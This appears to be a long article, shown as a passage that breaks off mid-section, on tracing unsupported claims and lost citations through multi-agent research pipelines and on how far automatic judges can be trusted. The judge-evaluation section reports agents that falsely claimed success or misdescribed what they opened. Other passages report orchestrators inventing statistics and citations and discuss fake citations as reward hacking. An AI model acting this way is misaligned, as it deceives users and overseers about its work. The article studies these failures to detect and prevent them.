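A research agent usually writes its report from notes rather than directly from web pages. A search tool selects extracts, one model condenses them into notes, and another turns the notes into a draft. If the collected text no longer fits in the model's input, a program may replace the older parts with a summary. Many systems give these steps to separate agents, each with its own model and instructions. The *orchestrator*, the agent that directs the others and assembles the final report, may never receive the original pages.

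Each time one step passes its output to the next, a claim can change, lose its citation, or both. By comparing the finished report with the pages the agent visited, a developer can find unsupported claims but not the step that needs fixing.

### One figure in six texts

In another invented example, a research agent reports on repairs to the Skerrin Point lighthouse.

| Text | Content | Citation |
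|---|---|---|
| Pages | Harbour authority: "Repairs will cost about £2.4 million." Council: "We will pay a quarter of the repairs." | – |
| Extracts | The same two sentences | Each carries its page's address |
| Researcher's note | Repairs will cost about £2.4 million, and the council will pay a quarter | Harbour authority only |
| Compressed memory | Lighthouse repairs: about £2.4m, council pays a quarter | None |
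| Draft | The council will pay about £600,000 towards the repairs | None |
| Final report | The council paid £600,000 for the repairs | History society |

A reader who follows the link finds nothing about repairs, and searching all the pages for "£600,000" also finds nothing. The intermediate texts show that the citations were lost and the content was changed at different steps, so correcting the content would not restore the citations. The note omitted the council's address, and the memory omitted the harbour authority's. The last rewrite turned a future payment into a past one and added an unrelated link.

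The orchestrator receives a researcher's note like any other tool output. If a claim matches the note, the orchestrator reported the note faithfully. To trace the claim to a page, a checker also has to compare the note with the text the researcher received.

### Passages that never reach the agent

The link can first break inside the search tool, which may not return a passage that supports the answer. *Programmatic Search Agents* (Qian, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied a tool that finds pages, filters and ranks them, and returns one passage from each of the best. The study followed 370 passages that the tool could choose from and that a language model had verified as supporting the answer to a BrowseComp-Plus question or one of the question's conditions. The tool returned 41.4% of them at the first opportunity and another 15.9% in a later search. The remaining 42.7% never reached the agent,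 though it may have learned some of the facts in them from other passages.

To measure the effect, the researchers replayed 55 runs up to the first search that left out a supporting passage. They then continued each run twice, once with the original result and once with the tool's chosen passage replaced by a supporting one from the same page. In the 30 runs where the original result contained no supporting passage, the swap raised the success rate from 63.3% to 80.0% and cut the average number of later search rounds from 10.7 to 3.9. In the other 25, the agent had already received some support, and the success rate was 88% with or without the swap.

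The size of the benefit is uncertain. The 30 runs came from two groups of tasks, which the researchers combined after inspecting both. After the swap, the number of searches fell in both groups, but the success rate rose in only one.

A log that lists only retrieved pages would not show which passages the tool left out.

Qian and colleagues propose letting the agent write short programs that store the pages it has found, filter them and extract passages. The agent can then return to a page for a different passage without searching again. Compared with the fixed tool, this raised average success across five models by 4.0 percentage points on the InfoSeek-Eval test and by 7.6 on BrowseComp-Plus.

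### Judging each agent against its own inputs

Once text has reached the agents, a checker can test each hand-over separately. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) compare a sentence only with what the agent that wrote it had received, so an agent that faithfully repeats another agent's error passes the check. This comparison is also more manageable, because an agent's inputs are usually much shorter than the hundreds of pages behind a report.

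For a sentence *s*, the verdict takes five steps:

1. A language model copies out all the passages in the agent's inputs that support *s*. If these passages together do not fully support it, the verdict is **hallucination**.
2. The model identifies the citations *C*(*p*) that belong to each passage *p*, including any in neighbouring sentences.
3. The procedure drops the passages without citations. If the rest no longer support *s*, the verdict is **uncited input reliance**.
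4. The model identifies the citations *C*(*s*) of the sentence itself.
5. If there are none, the verdict is **uncited output**. Otherwise, the procedure keeps only passages with *C*(*p*) ⊆ *C*(*s*), meaning that the sentence repeats all of the passage's citations. If these passages do not support *s*, the verdict is **insufficient citations**. If they do, the sentence passes.

In step 1, a program checks that the copied passages appear word for word in the inputs. If the model fails several times to produce usable passages, the sentence is left out of the results.

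The lighthouse example has one error of each type. The researcher's note has insufficient citations because it omits the council's page. The memory entry is an uncited output, and the draft relies on uncited input. The final sentence is a hallucination because its input described a future payment.

If a note cites two pages for the same fact and the orchestrator keeps only one, step 5 drops that passage, even if the remaining page supports the fact by itself. Some of the "insufficient citations" may therefore be harmless.

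"Hallucination" here means only that the agent's inputs don't support a claim. In one case, an orchestrator wrote a sentence about a study of how much Japanese consumers would pay for safer food. Parts of the sentence appeared in none of the orchestrator's inputs, but some of those parts were in the cited study. Hirsch and colleagues suspect that they came from the model's existing knowledge.

### Which agents make the most mistakes

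The study applied the procedure to the three highest-ranked open systems on a leaderboard for research agents in May 2026: Nvidia's AI-Q, ModelScope's MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit. In all three, searcher agents extract or summarise page text, researcher agents write notes from it, and an orchestrator writes the report. MS-Agent also has a reporter that drafts the chapters, and AI-Q has a planner. GPT-5 mini judged up to ten sentences per agent for each of 20 questions, and its verdicts matched the human ones for 76% of the sentences that people also labelled.

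| | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sentences or extracts with a mistake** | | | |
| Searcher: extracts | 3.8% | 6.4% | – |
| Searcher: summaries | 62.0% | 0.9% | 14.9% |
| Researcher | 70.8% | 46.6% | 50.0% |
| Planner | 22.0% | – | – |
| Reporter | – | 61.6% | – |
| Orchestrator | 30.9% | 16.8% | 92.5% |
| **Final report** | | | |
| Citation recall | 58.7% | 28.5% | 7.1% |
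| Errors traced to the orchestrator | 84.7% | 52.6% | 100% |

Steps that handle one page at a time make the fewest mistakes. MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit summarise each page separately, while AI-Q's search service writes one summary of all the pages it returns for a query. That service also uses a different model, so the number of pages may not explain the whole difference in mistakes.

The kind of mistake seems to depend on how capable the model is. AI-Q's researcher runs on a small open model, and 79% of its mistakes were hallucinations, compared with 31% for the orchestrator, which runs on GPT-5.2. In MS-Agent, hallucinations made up 92% of the researcher's mistakes and none of the orchestrator's. TrajectoryKit uses the same small model throughout, and most of the mistakes at every stage were hallucinations. Hirsch and colleagues acknowledge they did not test this by swapping the models.

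### Tracing an error back from the final report

Many of an agent's mistakes never reach the reader, because later agents use only part of its output. So the researchers also started from sentences in the final report whose citations did not support them. They applied the five steps to the agent that wrote the sentence. If they found no error there, they checked the agents that supplied the supporting passages, and continued until they found an error or reached a page.

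In AI-Q, 84.7% of the errors traced this way were attributed to the orchestrator, 14.8% to a researcher and 0.4% to the searcher. Yet the orchestrator had a much lower rate of mistakes than the researcher. Its share is high partly because everything in the report passes through it, and partly because the method works backwards and stops at the first error it finds. If a researcher misread a page and the orchestrator then dropped the citation, the error is attributed to the orchestrator. The 84.7% is therefore the share of errors in which the last writer made a mistake, and earlier steps may also have gone wrong in those cases.

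About 31% of AI-Q's final errors were hallucinations, and most of the rest were lost or incomplete citations. Only about 11% of MS-Agent's final errors were hallucinations. Its reports sometimes cited the label of an internal note, such as "Note: 02e74b", which means nothing to a reader. A developer with the log can repair such a citation by looking up the note's sources. TrajectoryKit's errors are harder to repair, because 95% of them were hallucinations. Its orchestrator often invented precise statistics and cited sources that did not contain them.

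Errors from earlier agents can be hard to spot in the finished text. In one AI-Q run, the search service's summary included a claim that a new US Space Force office would share tracking data with civilian users. None of the pages it summarised contained this. The researcher repeated the claim with links to those pages, and the orchestrator kept both. In another run, the researcher invented a procedure for scheduling computing capacity on Google's cloud, including commands that were not in the cited manual. The orchestrator reduced this to a vague remark about "managed capabilities", which looks more plausible than the invented commands, and kept the link to the manual.

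### Two small changes to AI-Q

Hirsch and colleagues used these results to choose two changes, which they tested separately on 50 questions. One replaced the researchers' notes, the least reliable texts in the system, with the original extracts from the pages the notes cited. The other added a sentence to the orchestrator's instructions telling it not to use information without citations.

| Version | Citation recall | Citation precision | Report quality |
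|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.5% ± 3.9 | 87.6% ± 3.0 | 52.6 ± 0.4 |
| Extracts instead of notes | 69.7% ± 4.1 | 94.1% ± 2.0 | 52.4 ± 0.7 |
| Added instruction | 69.6% ± 3.2 | 91.0% ± 2.3 | 52.6 ± 0.6 |

Both changes raised citation recall by about five percentage points without lowering the quality score. The standard errors (the figures after ±) are nearly as large as the gain, so 50 questions are too few to establish its size.

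The instruction reduced uncited output from 48% to 13% of the errors in the final report, but the share of all citation errors that arose at the orchestrator fell only from 70% to 60%. The model apparently added citations to sentences that previously had none, but often left out some of the citations those sentences needed.

### Following a claim through a graph

Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *VeriTrail*, follow each claim in the final answer back through every intermediate text. They treat the process as a graph in which each node is a piece of text. An arrow runs from node *u* to node *v* if a model received *u* when it wrote *v*. The inputs of a node are then:

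> src(*v*) = all nodes *u* with an arrow from *u* to *v*

The method starts with the inputs of the final answer and repeats these steps for each claim:

1. Split the current nodes into numbered sentences. A language model returns the numbers of those that strongly imply that the claim, or part of it, is true or false. A program discards numbers that do not exist, so the model cannot invent evidence.
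2. A model decides whether the evidence fully supports the claim. It can also answer "inconclusive".
3. If the claim is supported or inconclusive, move to the inputs of the nodes that supplied evidence. If it is unsupported, move to the inputs of all the nodes just checked, in case step 1 missed something.
4. Stop at the source documents, or after *q* unsupported verdicts in a row.

If an intermediate text supports a claim but the texts it was based on do not, the error probably began in that intermediate text. If even the texts used to write the final answer don't support the claim, the error probably began in the final answer.

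Microsoft's blog post *VeriTrail* gives an example of the second case. The final answer stated that problems with repairing electric car batteries contribute to slow car sales in China. One of the texts behind it suggested that battery disposal and repair "may also contribute" to slow sales. An earlier text connected such problems with China's electric car market. The final answer merged the two and dropped the "may". Both checks found the claim unsupported, so the method located the error in the final answer.

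Metropolitansky and Larson tested VeriTrail on 734 claims from summaries of 22 books and 560 claims from answers based on 1,479 news articles. Each cell gives the result for books, then for news. VeriTrail and the simpler search method both used GPT-4o.

| Method | Unsupported claims caught | Supported claims wrongly flagged | Cost per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriTrail, *q* = 1 | 86.5%, 89.8% | 17.2%, 23.8% | $0.90, $1.22 |
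| VeriTrail, *q* = 3 | 70.8%, 55.9% | 3.6%, 3.3% | $1.20, $2.12 |
| Search the sources, then judge | 69.8%, 57.5% | 16.7%, 9.5% | $0.12, $0.04 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro with all the sources | 31.2%, 70.1% | 9.7%, 54.9% | $0.38, $3.37 |
| Human annotators | – | – | $1.65, $2.41 |

VeriTrail catches the most unsupported claims with *q* = 1, so that setting suits a search for untraceable statements. Raising *q* to 3 produces far fewer false alarms but misses more unsupported claims. Checking a report with 100 claims at *q* = 1 would cost about $90 to $120 with GPT-4o. Gemini 2.5 Flash reduced that to between $9 and $14 and still gave better results than the simpler methods. The cost stays manageable because VeriTrail checks only part of the graph. At *q* = 1, it checked about 0.3% of the nodes in the news graphs, which had 114,368 nodes on average.

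The graph is not the main reason for the better detection, at least on books. In a smaller experiment, the researchers kept the graph but replaced the model that selects sentences with an ordinary similarity search. This version's best F1 score was 77.7 on news and 61.5 on books, compared with 72.2 and 66.6 for searching the sources directly. Having a model read and select the evidence mattered on both sets. The graph's particular contribution is to show where an error entered, but the human labels record only whether each final claim is supported, so they can't be used to confirm that VeriTrail identifies the right stage. Neither test involved browsing the web.

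### Errors in planning and summarising

Both methods start from sentences, so they miss cases where the agent researched the wrong question, such as searching for any jobs when the user asked for full-time ones.

Zhan and colleagues, whose claim check separates fabrication from misattribution, also examined the agents' plans. They reconstructed the runs of five commercial agents and an open one from Salesforce as repeated rounds of planning, searching and summarising. They split each question into its conditions and each plan into single actions. A language model checked whether each action departed from the request or built on an earlier unsupported claim. They also ranked the actions against the conditions to find which conditions the agent had never addressed.

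| Agent | Claims fabricated | Claims misattributed | Conditions ignored | Actions off the request | Actions built on an earlier error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 11.0% | 11.0% | 18.8% | 0.4% | 1.1% |
| OpenAI | 14.6% | 7.5% | 4.2% | 3.9% | 0.6% |
| Perplexity | 9.8% | 12.2% | 18.4% | 3.1% | 0.2% |
| Qwen | 11.5% | 11.4% | 10.5% | 1.9% | 1.8% |
| Grok | 15.1% | 12.6% | – | – | – |
| Salesforce | 10.6% | 21.4% | 28.5% | 2.2% | 0.9% |

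Grok's interface does not show its plans. The rates are higher than in ordinary use because the researchers chose 75 of the 100 tasks for having caused errors in two other agents, and altered the other 25 to have no answer. Still, a single score would hide large differences. For example, OpenAI's agent ignored the fewest conditions but had the second-highest rate of fabrication.

Zhan and colleagues argue that early errors spread through a run. In Gemini's and OpenAI's runs, more than 57% of the errors that led to later ones occurred in the first third. That figure doesn't measure how often errors spread, and fewer than 2% of any agent's actions built on an earlier error. The researchers also linked two claims if the first implied the second, so an agent that only repeats a mistake can appear to pass it on.

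Agents also used far fewer passages from later searches, even when the results became more relevant. The researchers interpret this as attachment to early findings, though a late search may also only confirm what the agent already knows. Among the most relevant material, agents ignored 83.6% of the small groups of similar passages and 74.4% of the large ones. Agents may therefore be more likely to leave out a qualification found on only one page than a point repeated on many.

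### Can a model find the responsible step by reading the whole run?

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentHallu*, tested this with 13 models on 693 runs from seven agent frameworks, of which 443 ended in a wrong but plausible answer. They define the responsible step as the earliest one whose correction would have led to the right answer:

> *t*\* = the smallest *t* for which correcting step *t* turns the wrong answer into the right one

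Human annotators identified this step with help from worked solutions. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, agreed with them in 41.1% of cases, compared with 8.7% for random guessing. The five commercial models averaged 35.7% and the eight open ones 10.9%. The commercial models averaged 34.6% on retrieval errors, such as a bad query or a summary that misrepresents its source, and did worst on tool-use errors, at 11.6%.

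GPT-5 found the step in 40.3% of runs with up to five steps but only 23.9% of those with eleven or more. Web research runs can be much longer. Showing GPT-5 the run one step at a time raised its overall accuracy from 32.7% to 42.7% but more than tripled the text it had to process.

These results probably understate what models can do on ordinary runs, because Liu and colleagues removed all runs on which four models had agreed. Newer models may also do better. The task is hard for people too, whose first choices of step agreed only 77.9% of the time. Still, the low accuracy is a good reason to store each agent's inputs and test one hand-over at a time.

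The two approaches can also identify different steps for the same error. *AgentHallu* looks for the earliest responsible step, while Hirsch and colleagues look for the latest. The earliest step is more useful for preventing an error, and the latest for finding the agent that could still have caught it. Fixing either step may leave other faults in place. Badave, Borse and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Final Answers*, found more than one type of error in 48.7% of the faulty runs they examined. Those agents monitored industrial equipment instead of browsing the web, but a developer who repairs one step of a research agent should still trace the errors again before assuming the other steps are sound.

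## How far can automatic checkers be trusted?

Most audits of research agents rely on an automatic judge, so the error rates they report depend on how accurate its verdicts are. Researchers test a judge by having people label a sample of the same claims or runs and counting how often the judge agrees with them. Even a judge that agrees with people 90% of the time can be nearly useless, depending on how many claims are unsupported and what happens to the claims it rejects.

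### Judges compared with human labels

Exact agreement is the share of items to which the judge and a person give the same label. Some agreement occurs by chance, especially if one label is much more common than the others. Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for this:

> κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) ÷ (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement, and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected if both sides assigned labels at random, each using every label as often as it actually did. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no better than chance. These two values mean the same for Krippendorff's alpha (α). For ordered scores, α counts a one-point gap as a smaller disagreement than a three-point gap.

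| Judge | What it decides | Sample | Exact agreement with people | Corrected for chance | People with each other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hirsch and colleagues | Which of six labels fits a sentence | 50 sentences | 76% | κ 0.62 | κ 0.71 |
| Gill and colleagues, all steps | Whether a step passed | 100 verdicts | 82% | κ 0.64 | – |
| The same, steps judged by a model | Whether a step passed | 100 verdicts | 89% | κ 0.69 | – |
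| Dong and colleagues (NavEval) | Whether a run succeeded | Runs of five agents | 91.2% | – | – |
| Singha Roy and colleagues, GPT-5 | Overstatement, 1 to 5 | 73 claims | 56% | α 0.68 | 58%, α 0.71 |
| The same, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Overstatement, 1 to 5 | 73 claims | 27% | α 0.41 | as above |
| The same, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Overstatement, 1 to 5 | 73 claims | 19% | α 0.11 | as above |
| Seo and colleagues | Five classifications | 200 items for each | – | κ 0.79–0.88 | α 0.81 or more |
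| *Verifiable by Construction* | Full, partial or no support | 70 claim–quote pairs | 89–91% | κ 0.81–0.86 | 91%, κ 0.85 |

The first two rows are closer than their percentages suggest, because chance would produce about 37% agreement with six labels but 50% with only pass and fail. The samples are also small. An observed 76% on 50 sentences is compatible with a true rate between about 63% and 86%, so the table is not enough to rank the judges.

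κ can be low even when people mostly agree. In *GeopoliticalQA* (2026), three analysts gave identical ratings in 63% of cases, and at least two agreed in 99%, but the average κ was only 0.24. Most items had the same high rating, so the agreement expected by chance was also high.

The rows for SmoothScore, Singha Roy and colleagues' measure, show how much agreement depends on the model used as the judge. Replacing GPT-5 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 cut agreement with the first annotator from an α of 0.68 to 0.11. Sonnet still ranked the claims in a similar order to the annotator, with a rank correlation of 0.51, but it scored them much more harshly, giving claims by Gemini Deep Research an average of 4.42, compared with the annotator's 2.71. Developers therefore need to measure agreement again whenever they change the judge's model or instructions.

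Dong and colleagues similarly found that a judge's agreement with people depends on the model it uses. WebJudge, an older judge, agreed with people on 71.2% of runs with GPT-4o and 81.0% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. NavEval, which also uses Claude Sonnet 4.5 but reads the browser's network requests, agreed with people on 91.2%, so the evidence a judge receives matters too.

### How far people agree

People agree most on short, narrow questions. In Fan, Chen and colleagues' *AgentProcessBench* (2026), annotators labelled 8,509 steps from 1,000 agent runs and agreed on 89.1%. Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, asked experts to rank pairs of whole research reports, and two experts gave the same verdict on only 55.0% of the pairs. Many of those disagreements were mild, with one expert seeing a tie and the other a winner. Giving half credit for these raises the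 figure to 82.9%.

The choice of annotator can also change a judge's apparent accuracy. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), three judges agreed with one annotator on 90% to 95% of claims and with another on 80% to 90%. The two annotators labelled different claims, which may explain part of the gap. But GPT-5.2 flagged 12 claims that the second annotator accepted, apparently because it applied the rule on overstatement more strictly.

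A checker's measured reliability also depends on how researchers ask people to assess it. In *A Tale of Two Graphs* (2026), five people read a judge's scores with its reasoning, marked each score as reasonable or unreasonable, and accepted 97.5%. This is much easier to achieve than agreement with labels people assign without seeing the judge's output, because a person can find a score reasonable even if they would have chosen a different one, and the judge's reasoning may sway them.

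### Long reports and agent runs

In the table, agreement is highest for judges that compare a claim with a short quote or a single page. Research reports are harder to check. When Hwang and colleagues had experts and a judge assess the same claims, the two agreed 69% of the time on whether the citations fully supported a claim and 75% on which citations helped. The judge was usually more lenient than the experts. In *Verifiable by Construction*, the judge was stricter than the annotator in every disagreement, so an auditor cannot assume that judges always err in the same direction.

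For whole runs, the main early test was *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025). Experts labelled 1,302 runs by web agents as successful or not, and the researchers compared 12 judges with these labels. They used two measures:

- Precision is the share of runs passed by the judge that the experts also passed.
- Recall is the share of runs passed by the experts that the judge also passed.

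No judge reached 70% precision. The best, based on GPT-4o, had a precision of 69.8%, so about three in ten of the attempts it marked as successful had failed. Its recall was 83.1%. The fixed rules that came with the tasks had a higher precision (83.8%) but a recall of only 55.9%, so they rejected about 44% of the successful attempts. For example, one rule required the exact answer "Acadia National Park" and rejected a full sentence that contained it.

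Judges often accepted the agent's account of what it had done. One agent failed several times to apply a search filter, then wrote that it had succeeded, and the judge repeated the claim. Another had to open the item in the second row and second column of a page. It opened one in the first row but described it as the right one, and the judge accepted that too. A judge checking whether an answer can be traced to a visited page could make the same mistake if it reads the agent's reasoning alongside the tool output.

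These judges used models that are now old, and NavEval's later results are much better, but long runs remain difficult. In 2026, Badave and colleagues tested trained classifiers on runs of industrial agents. They measured AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen faulty run receives a higher risk score than a randomly chosen sound one. The best classifier of whole runs scored 0.689, where guessing would score 0.5. A simple rating of clarity and justification, available while the agent was still working, scored 0.908. Judges agreed with each other only moderately (κ = 0.456).

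### Why the share of unsupported claims matters

Suppose a checker reads 1,000 claims, of which 100 are unsupported. It catches 85% of those and wrongly flags 10% of the other 900. That gives 85 correct flags and 90 false ones, so fewer than half of its 175 flags are right. The same checker looks much better or worse when the share of unsupported claims changes:

| Unsupported claims in 1,000 | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
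|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 17 | 98 | 15% |
| 100 | 85 | 90 | 49% |
| 400 | 340 | 60 | 85% |

In the middle row, the checker reaches the right verdict on 895 claims, while a program that accepted every claim would be right on 900. A checker that never flags a claim can therefore have higher overall accuracy than one that does.

*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) uses a judge that searches the web to decide whether a cited work exists. On a first sample of 50 citations, the judge agreed with human labels 96% of the time. But answering "real" every time would have scored 88%, because that share of the citations was real, and the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

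A second sample of 150 contained more fabricated citations. On this sample, the system was right 71.9% of the time after weighting, compared with 54.6% for always answering "real". It caught 78.1% of the fabricated citations, and 78.1% of the citations it called fabricated were fabricated. The second sample was harder by design and came from different models, so the fall from 96% to 71.9% doesn't mean the judge got worse. One person, the study's author, supplied all the labels.

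NavEval's agreement rate needs the same caution. In the test's first protocol, people passed only 9.2% of the runs by SeeAct, the weakest agent. A judge that failed every SeeAct run would have agreed with them 90.8% of the time, only slightly less than NavEval's 92.2%. If both figures cover the same runs, only about 56% of the SeeAct runs that NavEval passed were real successes. The same calculation gives about 85% for Gemini, which succeeded far more often.

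### False alarms across a whole report

Like errors in the claims themselves, false flags add up over a long report. If a checker wrongly flags 2% of supported claims and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false flag in a fully supported report with 50 claims is:

> 1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64%

With a false-alarm rate of 10%, it is over 99%. Clustering would again lower these figures.

To keep the chance below 5%, the checker could wrongly flag only about one supported claim in 1,000. The human-labelled samples in the table are too small to confirm a rate that low. To be 95% confident of it, a tester would need to run the checker on about 3,000 supported claims with no false flags.

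### When the checker cannot verify a claim

Many checkers have a third verdict for claims they can't decide. It covers both claims where the available evidence is inconclusive and claims where the checker never got to see the evidence. Naboulsi tried to separate the two in a pre-registered study, one with a public plan that predates the data. The judge examined 6,852 citations that a database lookup had already marked as real. It called 188 of them "unverifiable", and in 45 of those cases (23.9%) its reasoning mentioned refused access, such as a blocked request or a cookie wall.

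| Field | Citations | Unverifiable | Of these, mention refused access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academic | 3,493 | 75 (2.2%) | 12 (16%) |
| Medical | 2,786 | 101 (3.6%) | 27 (27%) |
| Legal | 573 | 12 | 6 |
| **All** | **6,852** | **188 (2.7%)** | **45 (23.9%)** |

The 23.9% is a minimum, because the keyword search that found these cases misses any in which a judge hit a paywall without mentioning it. The legal numbers are too small for reliable percentages.

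The problem also differs by field. For medical citations, the judge often got stuck at publishers' paywalls. For legal ones, it tended to confirm quickly that a case of that name existed and stop there. A low share of unverifiable citations can therefore mean that the check was superficial. Academic databases also don't cover US case law, so failing to find a court decision there is no evidence that it doesn't exist.

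The judge's "unverifiable" verdicts were also unstable. Naboulsi had it repeat 250 verdicts from a period when it had searched less. Of the 33 citations it had originally labeled unverifiable, it now labeled 14 real and 14 fabricated, and only 5 kept their label.

The judge's other verdicts also shifted during the study. Across 31,980 citations, the share it classified as fabricated rose from 37% in the first part to 49% in the second, although the mix of citations hardly changed. The share was 50% in the third part, after the judge had resumed searching as much as before. Long audits that use a judge with live web access should therefore retest it at intervals on the same small set of labelled claims to detect such shifts.

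An audit should report unavailable pages separately from undecided claims. It can then give a range for the error rate by counting all unresolved claims first as supported and then as unsupported. Checking claims against the page text stored in the run's log avoids most of the problem of unavailable pages.

### What accuracy is enough?

Ranking systems requires the least accuracy from a checker. Suppose 10% of one agent's claims and 20% of another's are unsupported. The checker from the example above would flag 17.5% and 25% of their claims. Both rates are too high and the gap between them is too small, but the order is right. All three SmoothScore judges ranked the three systems in the labelled sample in the same order as the annotator, even though the judges' scores were very different. NavEval ranked all six agents in the same order as people did, although it overestimated every success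 rate.

Ranking systems with an automatic judge works only if the judge makes similar errors on every system. In Lù and colleagues' data for WebArena, a set of tasks on self-hosted websites, experts passed 42.3% of the GPT-4o agent's runs and 33.3% of Qwen2.5-VL's. The GPT-4o judge reversed that order, passing 50.0% and 52.6% respectively. Hwang and colleagues found that their judge consistently rated reports by one system, Elicit, more highly than experts did. Anyone using a judge to rank systems should have people label some output from each one, particularly when the scores are close.

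When a checker is used to choose which claims a person should review, missed errors matter more than false alarms. A reviewer who reads the 175 claims flagged by the example checker finds 85 of the 100 unsupported ones, compared with about 17 if the 175 were chosen at random. The 15 unsupported claims that the checker missed are among the 825 it accepted, so the reviewer should also read a sample of those to estimate how many errors get through.

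The best setting depends on how much time the reviewer has. VeriTrail's sensitive setting (*q* = 1) catches more unsupported claims than its cautious one (*q* = 3) but also raises more false alarms. If one claim in ten were unsupported, its error rates on books imply that about 36% of its flags would be right at *q* = 1, compared with 69% at *q* = 3.

Rejecting an answer automatically requires far more accuracy, because nobody corrects the false alarms. A second checker with the same error rates as the first, but independent errors, would reduce the original 175 flags to 72 correct ones and 9 false ones. Two language models probably share many errors, however, so the real improvement would be smaller. It is safer to treat a flag as a request for evidence and let the agent name the passage that supports the claim. A person can usually check one passage quickly, whereas confirming that no passage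 in a long run supports a claim could take hours.

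## Can agents be built and trained so that their answers are traceable?

A checker who starts from a finished report has to search the whole run for passages that might support each claim. The agent could save the checker that work if, as it writes, it stores a *provenance record* that links each claim to the exact observation and passage it is based on. WebGPT's stored quotes were an early version of this.

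An outsider can reconstruct sources afterwards without the developer's help, even for products that keep no such records. But the search may turn up a passage the agent never relied on, or miss one it paraphrased heavily. A record narrows the check to a named passage, though someone still has to verify it because the agent may have named the wrong one.

### Writing the record with the sentence

Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *TRACER*, trained a model to write at least one record for every sentence of its answer. The model, Qwen3-VL-8B, answers questions about images using seven tools, including text recognition, a calculator and Google search. Each record has three parts:

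- **Tool turn:** the tool call that returned the evidence.
- **Source text:** a passage copied exactly from what that call returned.
- **Relation:** *quotation* if the sentence repeats the passage, *compression* if it shortens it, and *inference* if it follows by combining, comparing or calculating.

For the lighthouse run, with invented wording for the two pages, the records would look like this:

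| Sentence | Tool turn | Source text | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lighthouse got electric light in 1934, 63 years after its first lighting | Open_2 | "converted to electricity in 1934" | Inference |
| (same sentence) | Open_4 | "first lit in 1871" | Inference |
| The tower is 31 metres tall | Search_3 | "31-metre tower" | Quotation |
| Tobias Renn designed it | – | – | – |

After checking a record's format, a verifier checks that the tool turn exists, that the source text appears in its output, and that the stated relation holds. A record is valid only if it passes all three checks. No valid record is possible for Renn, because a made-up passage about the designer would fail the source check, and the real passage about the first lighting would fail the relation check.

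Call numbers need to mean the same thing when records are created and when they are checked. TRACER's prompt for creating training records numbers all calls in a run together, while its prompt for checking records numbers each tool's calls separately. If a checker counted only page openings, Open_2 would refer to the harbour authority's page instead of the history society's, and a valid record would fail the check.

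### Training and results

Yu and colleagues trained TRACER on examples built from existing runs with known answers. Another model wrote an answer with source records for each run afterwards, so TRACER learned from reconstructed records. They kept 14,183 of 23,655 examples, dropping those with wrong answers, broken formats or records that a language model judged invalid. They also removed each cited passage and discarded the example if the answer and its records stayed the same. This favours passages that affected the output, but it can also discard good records when two tools returned the same fact.

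After learning from these examples, the model went through reinforcement learning, in which it tries each question several times and shifts towards the attempts that earn the most reward:

> reward = correct × traceable × (1 + 0.5 × cited tool calls ÷ all tool calls)

"Correct" and "traceable" are each 0 or 1, and a single invalid record gives the whole answer a score of 0. The table shows results on 2,550 test questions. An answer counts as traceable if all its records pass a check by Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the last column depends on that model's judgments.

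| Version | Correct | Tool calls | Traceable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to use tools, without records | 70.9% | 4,949 | – |
| Trained on examples with records | 73.6% | 4,034 | 77.5% |
| With reinforcement learning as well | 78.2% | 3,486 | 93.6% |
| The same, without the bonus for cited calls | 75.1% | 4,251 | 87.3% |
| The same, without the traceability requirement | 74.6% | 3,839 | 91.7% |

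Writing records did not make the model less accurate, and the records also showed where it did unnecessary work. Asked when a motorcycle manufacturer entered racing, one version ran text recognition on the image but cited only the image description and a search result. After reinforcement learning, the model skipped the text recognition and still answered correctly.

Removing the traceability requirement lowered the traceable share by two points, less than removing the bonus did. This may be because a tool call earned the bonus only if a valid record cited it, so the bonus also rewarded valid records. None of these versions added citations after writing, so the experiment doesn't show whether recording sources during writing is better, or by how much.

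Web research would be harder. The bonus counts a search as wasted if no sentence cites it, even if it led the agent to the right page, as the first search did in the lighthouse run. The answers in TRACER's data also average only 2.4 sentences. Even if each record independently had a 97% chance of passing, about 95% of reports with 100 records would earn zero, and the model would learn little from them.

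A valid record also doesn't prove that the passage influenced the answer, as Yu and colleagues acknowledge.

### Why more detailed logs are not enough

Wang and colleagues surveyed 71 works on recording and analysing agent runs, and distinguished several levels of detail. The examples here apply those levels to the lighthouse run.

| Level | Example | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| Run | The agent answered after four tool calls | Rough audit |
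| Step | In step 2, it opened the history society's page | Finding faults |
| Tool call and its inputs | In step 3, it searched for the tower's height | Blocking unsafe actions |
| Claim | The 1934 claim rests on a sentence from step 2 | Tracing facts to sources |
| Word or passage | "1934" in the answer matches "1934" on the page | The most detailed tracing, at the highest cost |

The software that runs an agent can automatically log which texts went into a step and which came out. It cannot log whether a text supports a claim, because that takes judgement, or whether the text influenced the claim, because that takes an experiment such as a replay. Wang and colleagues therefore advise developers to log each step and put the remaining effort into replay tools and a fixed procedure for judging support.

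Keeping claim-level records for long runs is still an unsolved problem. A fact can change at every hand-over, as in the lighthouse repairs example, and a link to the previous text leads back only one step. In the systems that Hirsch and colleagues audited, a TRACER-style record in the final report would point to a researcher's note. That note would need its own records, and so would every text between it and the page.

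Developers also lack a good way to test such a chain. None of the 25 benchmark entries in the survey's catalogue covers the whole chain. Benchmarks for answers based on retrieved documents label the evidence but leave out tools and memory, while the security benchmarks include tool calls but don't label the evidence for each claim.

### Proving that a page was delivered

Someone who controls the log could edit a stored page so that it appears to support a claim. A tamper-evident log makes such changes detectable. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, built a prototype that works as follows:

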